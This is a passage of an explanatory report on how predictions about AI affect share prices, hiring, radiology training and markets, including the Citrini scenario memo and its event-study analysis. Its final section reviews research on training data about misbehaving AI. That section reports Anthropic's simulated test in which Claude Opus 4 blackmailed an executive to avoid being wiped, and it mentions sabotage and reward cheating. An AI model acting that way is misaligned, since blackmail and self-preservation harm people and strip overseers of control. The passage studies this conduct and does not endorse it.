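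A new technology can make *f* rise in the same way. If δ₁ is the extra growth in dividends that investors expect from the technology next year, δ₂ the extra growth the year after, and so on, the technology adds

δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

to *p* today. For example, one extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years would justify a price about 9 per cent higher immediately. Chen and colleagues simulated markets that had a new technology but no bubble. The usual test found a bubble in 93 to 100 per cent of them, when it should have raised a false alarm in only 5 per cent.

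They then estimated how far productivity, spending on information technology and new patents could explain movements in real share prices, and tested whether the unexplained part was explosive. During the dot-com boom, it was explosive from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the crash, but they found no explosive part in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025.

This is evidence against a bubble in the share prices that Chen and colleagues studied, but not proof. They acknowledge that a boom can itself increase spending and patents. If companies build data centres because their share prices are high, the test will count that spending as a sound reason for the high prices. The results for Tesla and Apple did show some explosive pricing. The study also ends in 2025, and it can't test the value of a private company such as OpenAI, which was worth $852 billion at the time of Musk's trial.

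Investors can also lose money on false claims without any bubble in this sense. If they believe an exaggerated forecast of what AI will do, they will expect higher dividends, and *f* will be too high even if *b* is zero. When the forecast fails, prices will fall. Investors can also undervalue a company and sell its shares because they overestimate how soon AI will replace its products. Such replacement was one worry in the share sell-off of February 2026. To find out whether exaggeration has raised prices, economists would have to compare what investors believed about AI's capabilities with what AI systems later did.

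The timing suggests that visible results brought in most of the money. Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence, which began in the early 2000s, and Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject did not set off a stock market boom. The Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, nearly doubled from its October 2022 low, following the release of ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues also point to early signs that AI is making some firms more productive. Speculation seems to have mattered most much earlier, when there was little to show and small sums could decide whether a laboratory existed. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, about half of what the four companies planned to spend every hour in 2026.

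## Predictions that AI will replace workers

Predictions that AI will soon do people's jobs have been common since the mid-2010s, and students, managers and shareholders have all had reason to act on them. People who buy shares because they overestimate AI mostly risk their own money, but a manager who overestimates it may dismiss staff who had no say, and a student may give up a career.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

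In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He thought it obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

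Hinton had some evidence for his forecast, because neural networks were improving quickly at recognising images, but he treated reading images as a radiologist's whole job. In a September 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa cited research at three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, taught, and talked to patients and other doctors. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, but many checked for only one condition, and some worked less well in hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

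Radiologists became harder to find. Mousa reported that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that in 2024 the country had 29 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needed, and forecast a shortfall of 39 per cent by 2029. The College represents radiologists and campaigns for more training places, but the rise in American pay also suggests a shortage. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

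Several surveys asked medical students whether AI put them off radiology. Sit and colleagues (2020) questioned 484 students at 19 British medical schools, and 49 per cent said AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. In a Canadian survey of 322 students, published in *Academic Radiology* in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had ruled it out. German students were less worried, and 83 per cent of the 263 surveyed by Pinto dos Santos and colleagues (2019) did not expect AI to replace radiologists.

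These surveys measured what students said they might do, and did not follow them to see which specialty they chose. Their questions were about AI in general, so the results can't separate the effect of Hinton's advice from that of everything else the students had heard. No study appears to have shown that such predictions reduced recruitment. The number of new radiologists depends mainly on how many training places governments and hospitals pay for. As long as there are more applicants than places, a prediction can discourage many students without leaving a place empty. It may still have deterred some good candidates, and some students who would have enjoyed the career.

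The advice would have done much more damage if the people who run training programmes had followed it. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in 2022, just after Hinton expected AI to take over their work.

### Cutting jobs before the AI works

Companies seem to have been more willing than hospitals to act on what AI might do. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives about how AI was affecting their workforces. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, 60 per cent of organisations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and 90 per cent had reduced or frozen hiring. Davenport and Srinivasan wrote that actual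 or planned cuts in anticipation of AI were thirty times as numerous as cuts resulting from AI already in use.

That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. It appears to count organisations rather than jobs, since 60 per cent is thirty times 2 per cent. A company that dismissed ten people would therefore count as much as one that dismissed ten thousand. The comparison also seems to include planned cuts on only one side. The survey relied on executives to explain their own motives, and an executive who cut staff because sales were poor may prefer to say that the company was preparing for the future.

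For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues used the Duke CFO survey, which Duke University runs with two regional Federal Reserve banks. Near the end of 2025, they asked 734 senior finance executives at American companies how much AI had changed total employment that year and how much it would change it in 2026. Separately, the executives described in their own words which roles AI would replace.

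Half of respondents said that AI would not replace any roles, 44 per cent named at least some that it would, and 6 per cent were unsure. Companies with 500 or more workers expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 per cent in 2026, while smaller ones expected a slight increase. Scaled up to the whole economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4 per cent of the total. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000.

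Even this range leaves out some of the uncertainty. The executives chose from broad bands, such as a 1 to 5 per cent fall in jobs, and Baslandze and colleagues used the midpoint of each. A company expecting to lose 1 per cent therefore counted as losing 3 per cent. The figures are also forecasts, and finance executives may be wrong about what AI will do. They already seem somewhat optimistic, because they reported larger productivity gains from AI than their companies' revenue and employment figures implied.

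The survey was also misreported. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) stated that 44 per cent of the executives planned AI-related job cuts, but they had said only that AI would replace some roles, and a company can move people in those roles to other work. The "9x" in the headline comes from dividing the 502,000 jobs by the roughly 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The first figure is a forecast of the net change in employment, including jobs that companies don't refill, while the second is a count of announced layoffs. The article was less alarming than its headline, and quoted John Graham, one of the researchers, saying that this was not the "doomsday job scenario".

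*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those who had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80 per cent reported workforce reductions. Companies with high returns from the technology had cut staff at almost the same rate as those with low or negative returns.

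This gives reason to doubt that dismissing people is what makes AI profitable, but it does not show that the cuts were mistakes. Some companies may not have had time to see a return, and those that cut staff may have had worse prospects to begin with. The 80 per cent figure also does not show how many people lost their jobs. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the study, described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Cuts of that kind would explain how most large companies can report them while total employment hardly changes.

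HCAMag cites research by Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6 per cent had rehired for more than half. Some said the AI had performed worse than they expected or had needed more human help. Managers may discover this kind of error within months, but by then the people they dismissed have lost income and may have taken other jobs.

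### Excuse or displacement?

A company that lays off workers to save money may find it convenient to blame AI. In February 2026 Sam Altman called this "AI washing", though he added that AI was also displacing some workers. Altman sells AI to employers, so he has reasons to play down the job losses and to insist that his products can do people's work.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts American layoffs by the reason employers give, attributed 49,135 to AI in the first four months of 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. Because these figures rely on employers' stated reasons, they can't show how many workers AI actually replaced. They also include workers laid off to help pay for AI, whether or not it could do their work. Microsoft and Meta, for example, have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash for data centres.

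If companies blame AI for layoffs to impress shareholders, it doesn't usually work. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) examined five years of announcements by American public companies and found that the average change in share price after AI-related layoffs was close to zero. There were exceptions, such as the payments company Block, whose shares jumped when it said it would cut staff because of AI. Companies may also be addressing employees or politicians, to whom blaming AI sounds better than admitting to having hired too many people.

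Ma found that in millions of reviews that employees posted online, comments about AI became much more negative after companies announced AI layoffs. Companies whose staff disliked AI also tended to be less productive. Workers who fear that a tool will replace them have little reason to make it succeed. Ma concludes that the layoffs undermine the gains they were supposed to produce, which would make the prediction behind them partly self-defeating. However, the link between attitudes and productivity is only a correlation, and people may dislike AI more at companies where it works badly.

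The best evidence of displacement concerns young workers. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to that of less exposed workers. In their August 2026 update the gap was 19 per cent. They compared workers within the same companies, so a general slump at a particular employer can't easily explain the difference. However, older workers in the same occupations did much better, and the title of the update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

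Other studies have found less evidence of harm to workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to official records in Denmark and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations they studied. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Neither finding rules out a problem confined to young Americans in a few occupations, because severe harm to a small group may barely change a national average. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom could account for part of the gap, since both came at about the same time as ChatGPT.

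Payroll records show the same fall in the number of young programmers whether managers stop hiring them because AI now writes the code or because it might do so next year. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey suggests that the second reason is common. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found may therefore be partly an effect of predictions about AI, and it could close again if those predictions fail.

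Both explanations are probably right about some companies. A finance department that needs savings, a chief executive who expects AI to improve and a program that already handles half the customers' questions can all contribute to the same decision. To tell how much the predictions mattered, researchers would need to know which jobs a company had planned to cut before its managers heard them, and none of the three surveys included that question. The harm from a wrong prediction could also take years to appear. A company that hires no beginners for five years because it expects AI to replace them will later have fewer experienced workers, much as the United States would have run short of radiologists if it had stopped training them.

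### A memo from 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack, a newsletter site. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah, an investment manager. It is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the preface, which describes the text as "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives its purpose as modelling an underexplored possibility.

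In the scenario, AI becomes as capable as its supporters hope, and this causes the crisis. The collapse happens in stages:

1. Programs that write code make it cheap to copy existing software, so software companies lose customers.
2. AI agents also replace businesses that act as middlemen. Dozens of new delivery apps, for example, take drivers away from DoorDash by giving them 90 to 95 per cent of the delivery fee.
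3. Companies under pressure dismiss office workers and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them and others dismiss more people.
4. The dismissed workers were well paid, so consumer spending falls, and some can no longer pay their mortgages.
5. Software companies default on their loans, and the losses spread through the financial system.

In the memo's scenario, by June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38 per cent. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that enriches the owners of computers but never reaches ordinary consumers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

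Van Geelen and Shah had no unpublished data about what AI could do, and the memo was speculation about how the economy might respond. According to a summary of his interview on the podcast Odd Lots, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), van Geelen put the probability of the scenario at only 10 to 15 per cent.

### What economists made of it

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply titled *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year earlier and that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. It also argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because companies have to reorganise around them, and that an AI system's ability to improve itself does not make customers adopt it any faster.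 It added that if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, demand for computing power would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

Figures from early 2026 are evidence against the idea that the collapse had already begun, but they can't refute a scenario set in 2028. Advertisements for engineers had also fallen by more than half since 2022 before they rose. The point about computing costs is stronger, because those costs would slow the spiral and are largely missing from the memo.

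Citadel Securities' main theoretical objection came from national accounting. Total output always equals total spending:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If output grows while consumption collapses, other spending must rise to make up the difference. Consumption is about two thirds of American output, so if it fell by a tenth while output stayed the same, other spending would have to rise by nearly 7 per cent of output. This is more than three times what companies were already investing in AI, which Citadel Securities put at 2 per cent of output. "Ghost GDP" therefore requires an enormous boom in investment or some other kind of spending, which the economy described in the memo could not support.

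This is a good argument against the combination of rising output and collapsing demand. It doesn't rule out a serious recession, because output and consumption could both fall. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman thought a recession was possible only if the people and companies that lost from AI were so indebted that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this. He was "quite sure" that the memo was wrong about the wider economy, but was willing to be persuaded that AI would disrupt businesses such as DoorDash.

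Shareholders could accept all these criticisms and still sell their shares. An investor in a payments company, for example, cares less about national accounts than about whether AI agents will avoid the company's fees.

### Share prices on 23 February

The next day the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent, the Nasdaq 1.1 per cent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 per cent (821 points). Commentators disagreed about the cause. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Choe (2026), in the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, blamed tariffs and fear of AI and did not mention the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

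There was plenty of other news. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and on the Saturday he announced a new worldwide tariff of 15 per cent. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) reports that the European Parliament then paused its approval of a trade deal with the United States. Anthropic had released a tool that scans software for security flaws, and investors learned that its Claude models could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. A snowstorm had also grounded thousands of flights.

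The reasons Choe and the market report *Stock Market Update* gave for falls in particular shares show how mixed the causes were:

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (drugs) | 16.4% | Disappointing drug trial |
| IBM (computing) | 13.1% | Claude and COBOL |
| CrowdStrike (security software) | 9.8% | Anthropic's security tool |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Investments in software companies |
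| Capital One (banking and cards) | 8.8% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| American Express (cards) | 7.2% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snow |

The falls in Capital One and American Express shares are the best evidence that the memo affected share prices. No new AI product threatened credit cards that day, whereas the memo's argument was that well-paid people would lose their jobs and stop spending. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* relays a CNBC report that people on trading floors were citing the memo to explain losses in software and financial shares. The news about COBOL better explains IBM's fall, which was by far the largest in the Dow.

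Fear of AI had been hurting shares for weeks. In early February, CNBC's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026) reported that software companies had already lost $1 trillion in value that year. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent on 12 February as investors sold companies that might lose from AI. That drop was bigger than the one on 23 February and came ten days before the memo was published.

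### How an event study could separate the causes

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first work out how the share would normally have moved on that day, given what the market did. The difference is the abnormal return:

*AR* = *R* − (α + β*M*)

Here *R* is the share's return on the day and *M* is the return of the market or some other benchmark. The numbers α and β come from several months of earlier prices, and β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. Suppose American Express has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. When the market falls by 1 per cent, one would expect the company's shares to fall by 1.2 per cent. They actually fell by 7.2 per cent, so the abnormal return is −6 per cent. If abnormal returns are usually within 1 or 2 per cent of zero, something unusual happened to the company.

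The calculation does not identify what it was. To separate the memo from the other news, a researcher could score each company on its exposure to each cause and estimate

*AR* = *a* + *b*₁ × memo + *b*₂ × coding tools + *b*₃ × tariffs + error

The memo score might be 1 for companies in industries that the memo predicted AI would damage and 0 for the rest. Then *b*₁ is the extra fall in those industries among companies equally exposed to coding tools and tariffs. Software companies help little in estimating *b*₁, because Anthropic's tools threatened them at the same time as the memo predicted damage to them. Delivery and card companies are much more useful because the memo predicted damage to them but the tools didn't threaten them.

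The timing within the day would help too. The tariff announcement and the memo were both public before trading began. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 nevertheless opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before shares in software and then financial companies began to fall. This pattern fits news that arrived during the morning, such as the COBOL story. It could also fit the memo if most traders read it only after the market opened, so a researcher would want minute-by-minute data on how fast it spread online.

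Two statistical problems would remain. If the memo pulled down the whole market, subtracting the market's return would remove part of the memo's effect. Shares in the same industry also move together, so twenty card and payment companies falling on one day are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. A sensible check is to see how often the same group fell that far behind the market on ordinary days.

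Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, did an event study of those days, but tested the effect of the news about COBOL. He compared 31 companies, using seven software and internet infrastructure companies as the benchmark. He dated the event to 24 February and summed abnormal returns from the day before to the day after. Eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems lost an average of 6.4 per cent relative to the benchmark, and 16 financial companies lost 2.6 per cent.

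Gong attributes this to Anthropic's news, but his financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which the memo may also have affected, and his method cannot separate the two effects. His results for different periods also show that nearly all the losses came on 23 February, the day before his official event. Subtracting the returns for one period from those for the other gives abnormal returns for that day of about −5.5 per cent for the computer services companies and −2.9 per cent for the financial ones.

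According to the same figures, the fall did not reverse within the week, as one might expect it to if traders had briefly mistaken fiction for news. Over the following two days, the financial companies regained only 0.3 per cent against the benchmark, and the computer services companies lost another 0.9 per cent. Both groups still showed a loss over the seven trading days from 19 to 27 February. Prices months later would be much weaker evidence of the memo's effect, because by then investors had many other reasons to buy or sell.

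### Why the label did not prevent a reaction

Van Geelen and Shah called the memo a scenario in its opening lines, and according to Askwho Casts AI, which published an audio version, they ended it by returning to February 2026 and presenting the collapse as a risk to prepare for. Critics of alarming forecasts often ask for such caveats, but some investors apparently still sold shares because of the memo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, described a danger that people would start to take the story as fact as it passed from phone to phone.

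That may have happened to some readers, but investors could have understood the label and still sold. Share prices depend on what investors think might happen, including unlikely disasters. If the S&P 500 would fall by 38 per cent in the scenario, and an investor who had never considered it now gives it a probability *p*, the index is worth roughly *p* × 38 per cent less to that investor. Van Geelen's own estimate of 10 to 15 per cent would justify a fall of about 4 to 6 per cent. Raising the probability by less than 3 percentage points would be enough to explain all of the 1 per cent fall on 23 February, even without the tariffs.

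Shares might have fallen further if the memo had not been labelled a scenario, since readers might have taken it for a forecast, but nobody published an unlabelled version to compare it with. A label only shows readers how confident the author is. They may still think the scenario is more likely than the author does, or sell because they expect other people to panic.

The reaction of shares surprised Van Geelen, who told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't have made it free" if he had known it would happen, according to Oninvest's *Alchemist who earned 200*. He saw the memo as a trigger for investors who were already anxious about AI, tariffs and international tension. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Shah went on the company's television channel, where he called for a tax on gains from AI and described a future in which companies cut 5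 per cent of white-collar workers within 18 months. A viewer who had not read the preface could easily have taken this for a prediction.

Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says made thousands of Americans panic even though the programme occasionally reminded listeners that it was a drama. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic, and that very few people had been listening. The tariffs and the earlier falls suggest that the story of a blog post crashing the stock market is also exaggerated.

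The damage was probably modest. Goldman Sachs economists estimated that month that a 10 per cent fall in share prices, if it lasted through the second quarter, would reduce American economic growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. At that ratio, a lasting fall of 1 per cent would reduce growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and the memo was responsible for only part of the fall. People who sold in a hurry may have lost money to those who bought from them. But the memo also prompted economists to argue in public about how mass layoffs would affect mortgages and lending, which banks and regulators might want to know before any such layoffs happen.

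Van Geelen wished he had charged for the memo. Doing so would have kept it from some nervous investors, but it would also have let his paying customers trade on it before everyone else, and Krugman and Citadel Securities might have taken longer to publicly explain its flaws.

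## Writing about misbehaving AI as training material for AI

The Citrini memo could move share prices only because people read it and acted on it. Writing about AI may also have an effect even if no person reads it, because AI companies train their systems on text from the internet. If a language model learns from stories and essays how an AI is likely to behave, speculation about hostile AI could help make the model hostile.

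### How a model learns what an AI is like

Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts it after each error. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. In post-training, the company turns the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the behaviour it wants. Many companies add a stage called midtraining between the two, which continues pretraining on a smaller amount of better text.

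A base model continuing a conversation between a person and an AI can only draw on what it has learned about AIs, some of which comes from science fiction and papers warning about AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the concern that a model trained on depictions of misalignment (an AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend) will behave that way. The AI researcher Alex Turner discussed this concern in a March 2025 essay on what he called self-fulfilling misalignment.

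Writing about misbehaving AI could come true through training data even if nobody believes it, whereas the rumour in Merton's bank run could come true only if depositors believed it. A novelist who finds killer robots absurd supplies much the same training text as a researcher who fears them.

### Training models on good and bad examples

The first controlled test came in January 2026, when Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. There were four versions:

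1. One learned from ordinary web text.
2. One learned from filtered text. A blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. It flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text.
3. One learned from ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems behaving badly.
4. One learned from ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems behaving well.

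The added text made up about 1 per cent of the total. It consisted of nearly 15 million documents that other AI models wrote in the style of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. In many of the documents about good behaviour, an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it.

Tice and colleagues scored the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action is harmful and would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by letting it avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own.

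A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the harmful action, averaged over eight ways of presenting them. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they could show whether a model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
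|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra text about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra text about good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |

All four models received the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column gives their scores when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The benefit of the text about good behaviour clearly remained after post-training. Training on that text lowered the model's scores in tests of general ability by between 2 and 4 percentage points on average.

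After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour picked the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such text only in midtraining, the rate of harmful choices rose to 67 per cent, and post-training reduced it only to 42 per cent, which was higher than the ordinary model's rate.

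These results are much better evidence that good examples help than that warnings cause harm. A model answering at random would score 50 per cent, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and the difference between them disappeared on the questions without matching documents. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Nobody knows how much two models trained on the same text would have differed by chance.

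The filtered model is more relevant to real warnings, because the text removed was mostly written by people, not produced for the experiment. Its lower scores suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. However, the blocklist removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening discussion, so the comparison cannot show that warnings caused the difference.

### From small models to large ones

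Small models are inexpensive enough that researchers can train several and change only the training text. Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a particular kind of writing. The experiment shows that descriptions of AI can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model hundreds of times bigger.

The models in the experiment also could not use tools or carry out long tasks, so Tice and colleagues measured which action the models picked from a list, not what they would do. The models' post-training left out the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that companies now use to teach models to reason.

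Synthetic text is also more focused on AI behaviour than most of what people write. Tice and colleagues tried adding old novels to the training data, rewritten to include a benevolent AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These worked much less well than documents about particular decisions, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. If so, an ordinary novel about a wicked AI may also have little effect.

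Later experiments give less reason to expect a lasting effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the effects of such documents tended to disappear when it trained models to reason, and that the documents brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests. In most of the settings OpenAI tried, documents about misaligned AI improved behaviour as much as documents about aligned AI. The documents may mainly have made the difference between good and bad conduct clearer to the model, in which case warnings about misaligned AI could even be useful training material.

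Baines and colleagues trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens of documents, many about AI dispatchers that follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, and then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

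The researchers then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before. Most of these results come from a single training run, and AI companies may have better methods, but the results suggest that a developer's own examples can easily outweigh a large amount of descriptive text, whether encouraging or alarming.

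### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a simulated company. In one version of the test, the model had the goal of serving American interests and could read and send company emails. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to have it wiped and was having an affair. In many runs it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

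A year later, Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ..." (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Ars Technica soon covered the news in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

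In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the company's own training. They considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, another part of post-training had encouraged it, or safety training had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

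Three of their measurements bear on this:

1. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved often under its own name.
2. Extra training on invented stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.
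3. When they put smaller models through further safety training by reinforcement learning, misbehaviour did not increase, and the models that had started out better stayed ahead.

The third result is good evidence that safety training had not caused the blackmail. The first suggests that the model had learned to associate good conduct with the name Claude and did not fully extend it to other characters. Neither result shows which text taught the model to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write that it "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs, but they did not trace the behaviour to particular documents or train a similar model without them. The stories about good AI might have helped even if stories about evil AI had not contributed to the problem.

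The experiment by Tice and colleagues with a filtered model comes closest to the missing test, but the model was far smaller than Claude and only answered multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and the words "we believe" in its public statement accurately reflected the evidence.

### How Anthropic changed its training

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI avoiding harmful actions in situations like those in tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the harmful action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

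Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. They thought this improvement was more likely to extend to other situations because the conversations were so unlike the tests.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. The technical version adds that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test, so their very low blackmail rates are weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

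Publicity about the test creates another difficulty, because later models may have been trained on articles describing both the test and the right answer. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published its study of the blackmail, so those models could not have learned about it.

Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tested, and that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

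### Other explanations for the blackmail

A model might resist being shut down even if nobody had ever written about evil AI. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that this resistance can be a side effect of training a system to pursue goals competently, since a system cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off. One response that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce fits this explanation well. The model reasons that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, so it needs to prevent this.

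The design of the test may also have encouraged blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenarios made a harmful action the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal. A model that took this action may have been solving the problem it was given, without having a general tendency to preserve itself.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports an experiment on ten models that supports this. When the models had an independently run channel for raising their concerns, the blackmail rate fell from about 39 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though the text they had learned from was the same.

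The same paper reports a finding that fits poorly with Anthropic's account. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. If so, one might have expected models to blackmail less often when their written reasoning indicated that they believed the situation was real, but they did so more often. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a character in a story would also say the situation was real.

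These explanations can be combined. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises earlier Anthropic research on models that learned to cheat for rewards in training and then began to misbehave in other ways. Adding training documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented the wider misbehaviour. The models learned to cheat from rewards, but associations learned from text seem to have determined whether they misbehaved in other ways.

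### What authors and developers could change

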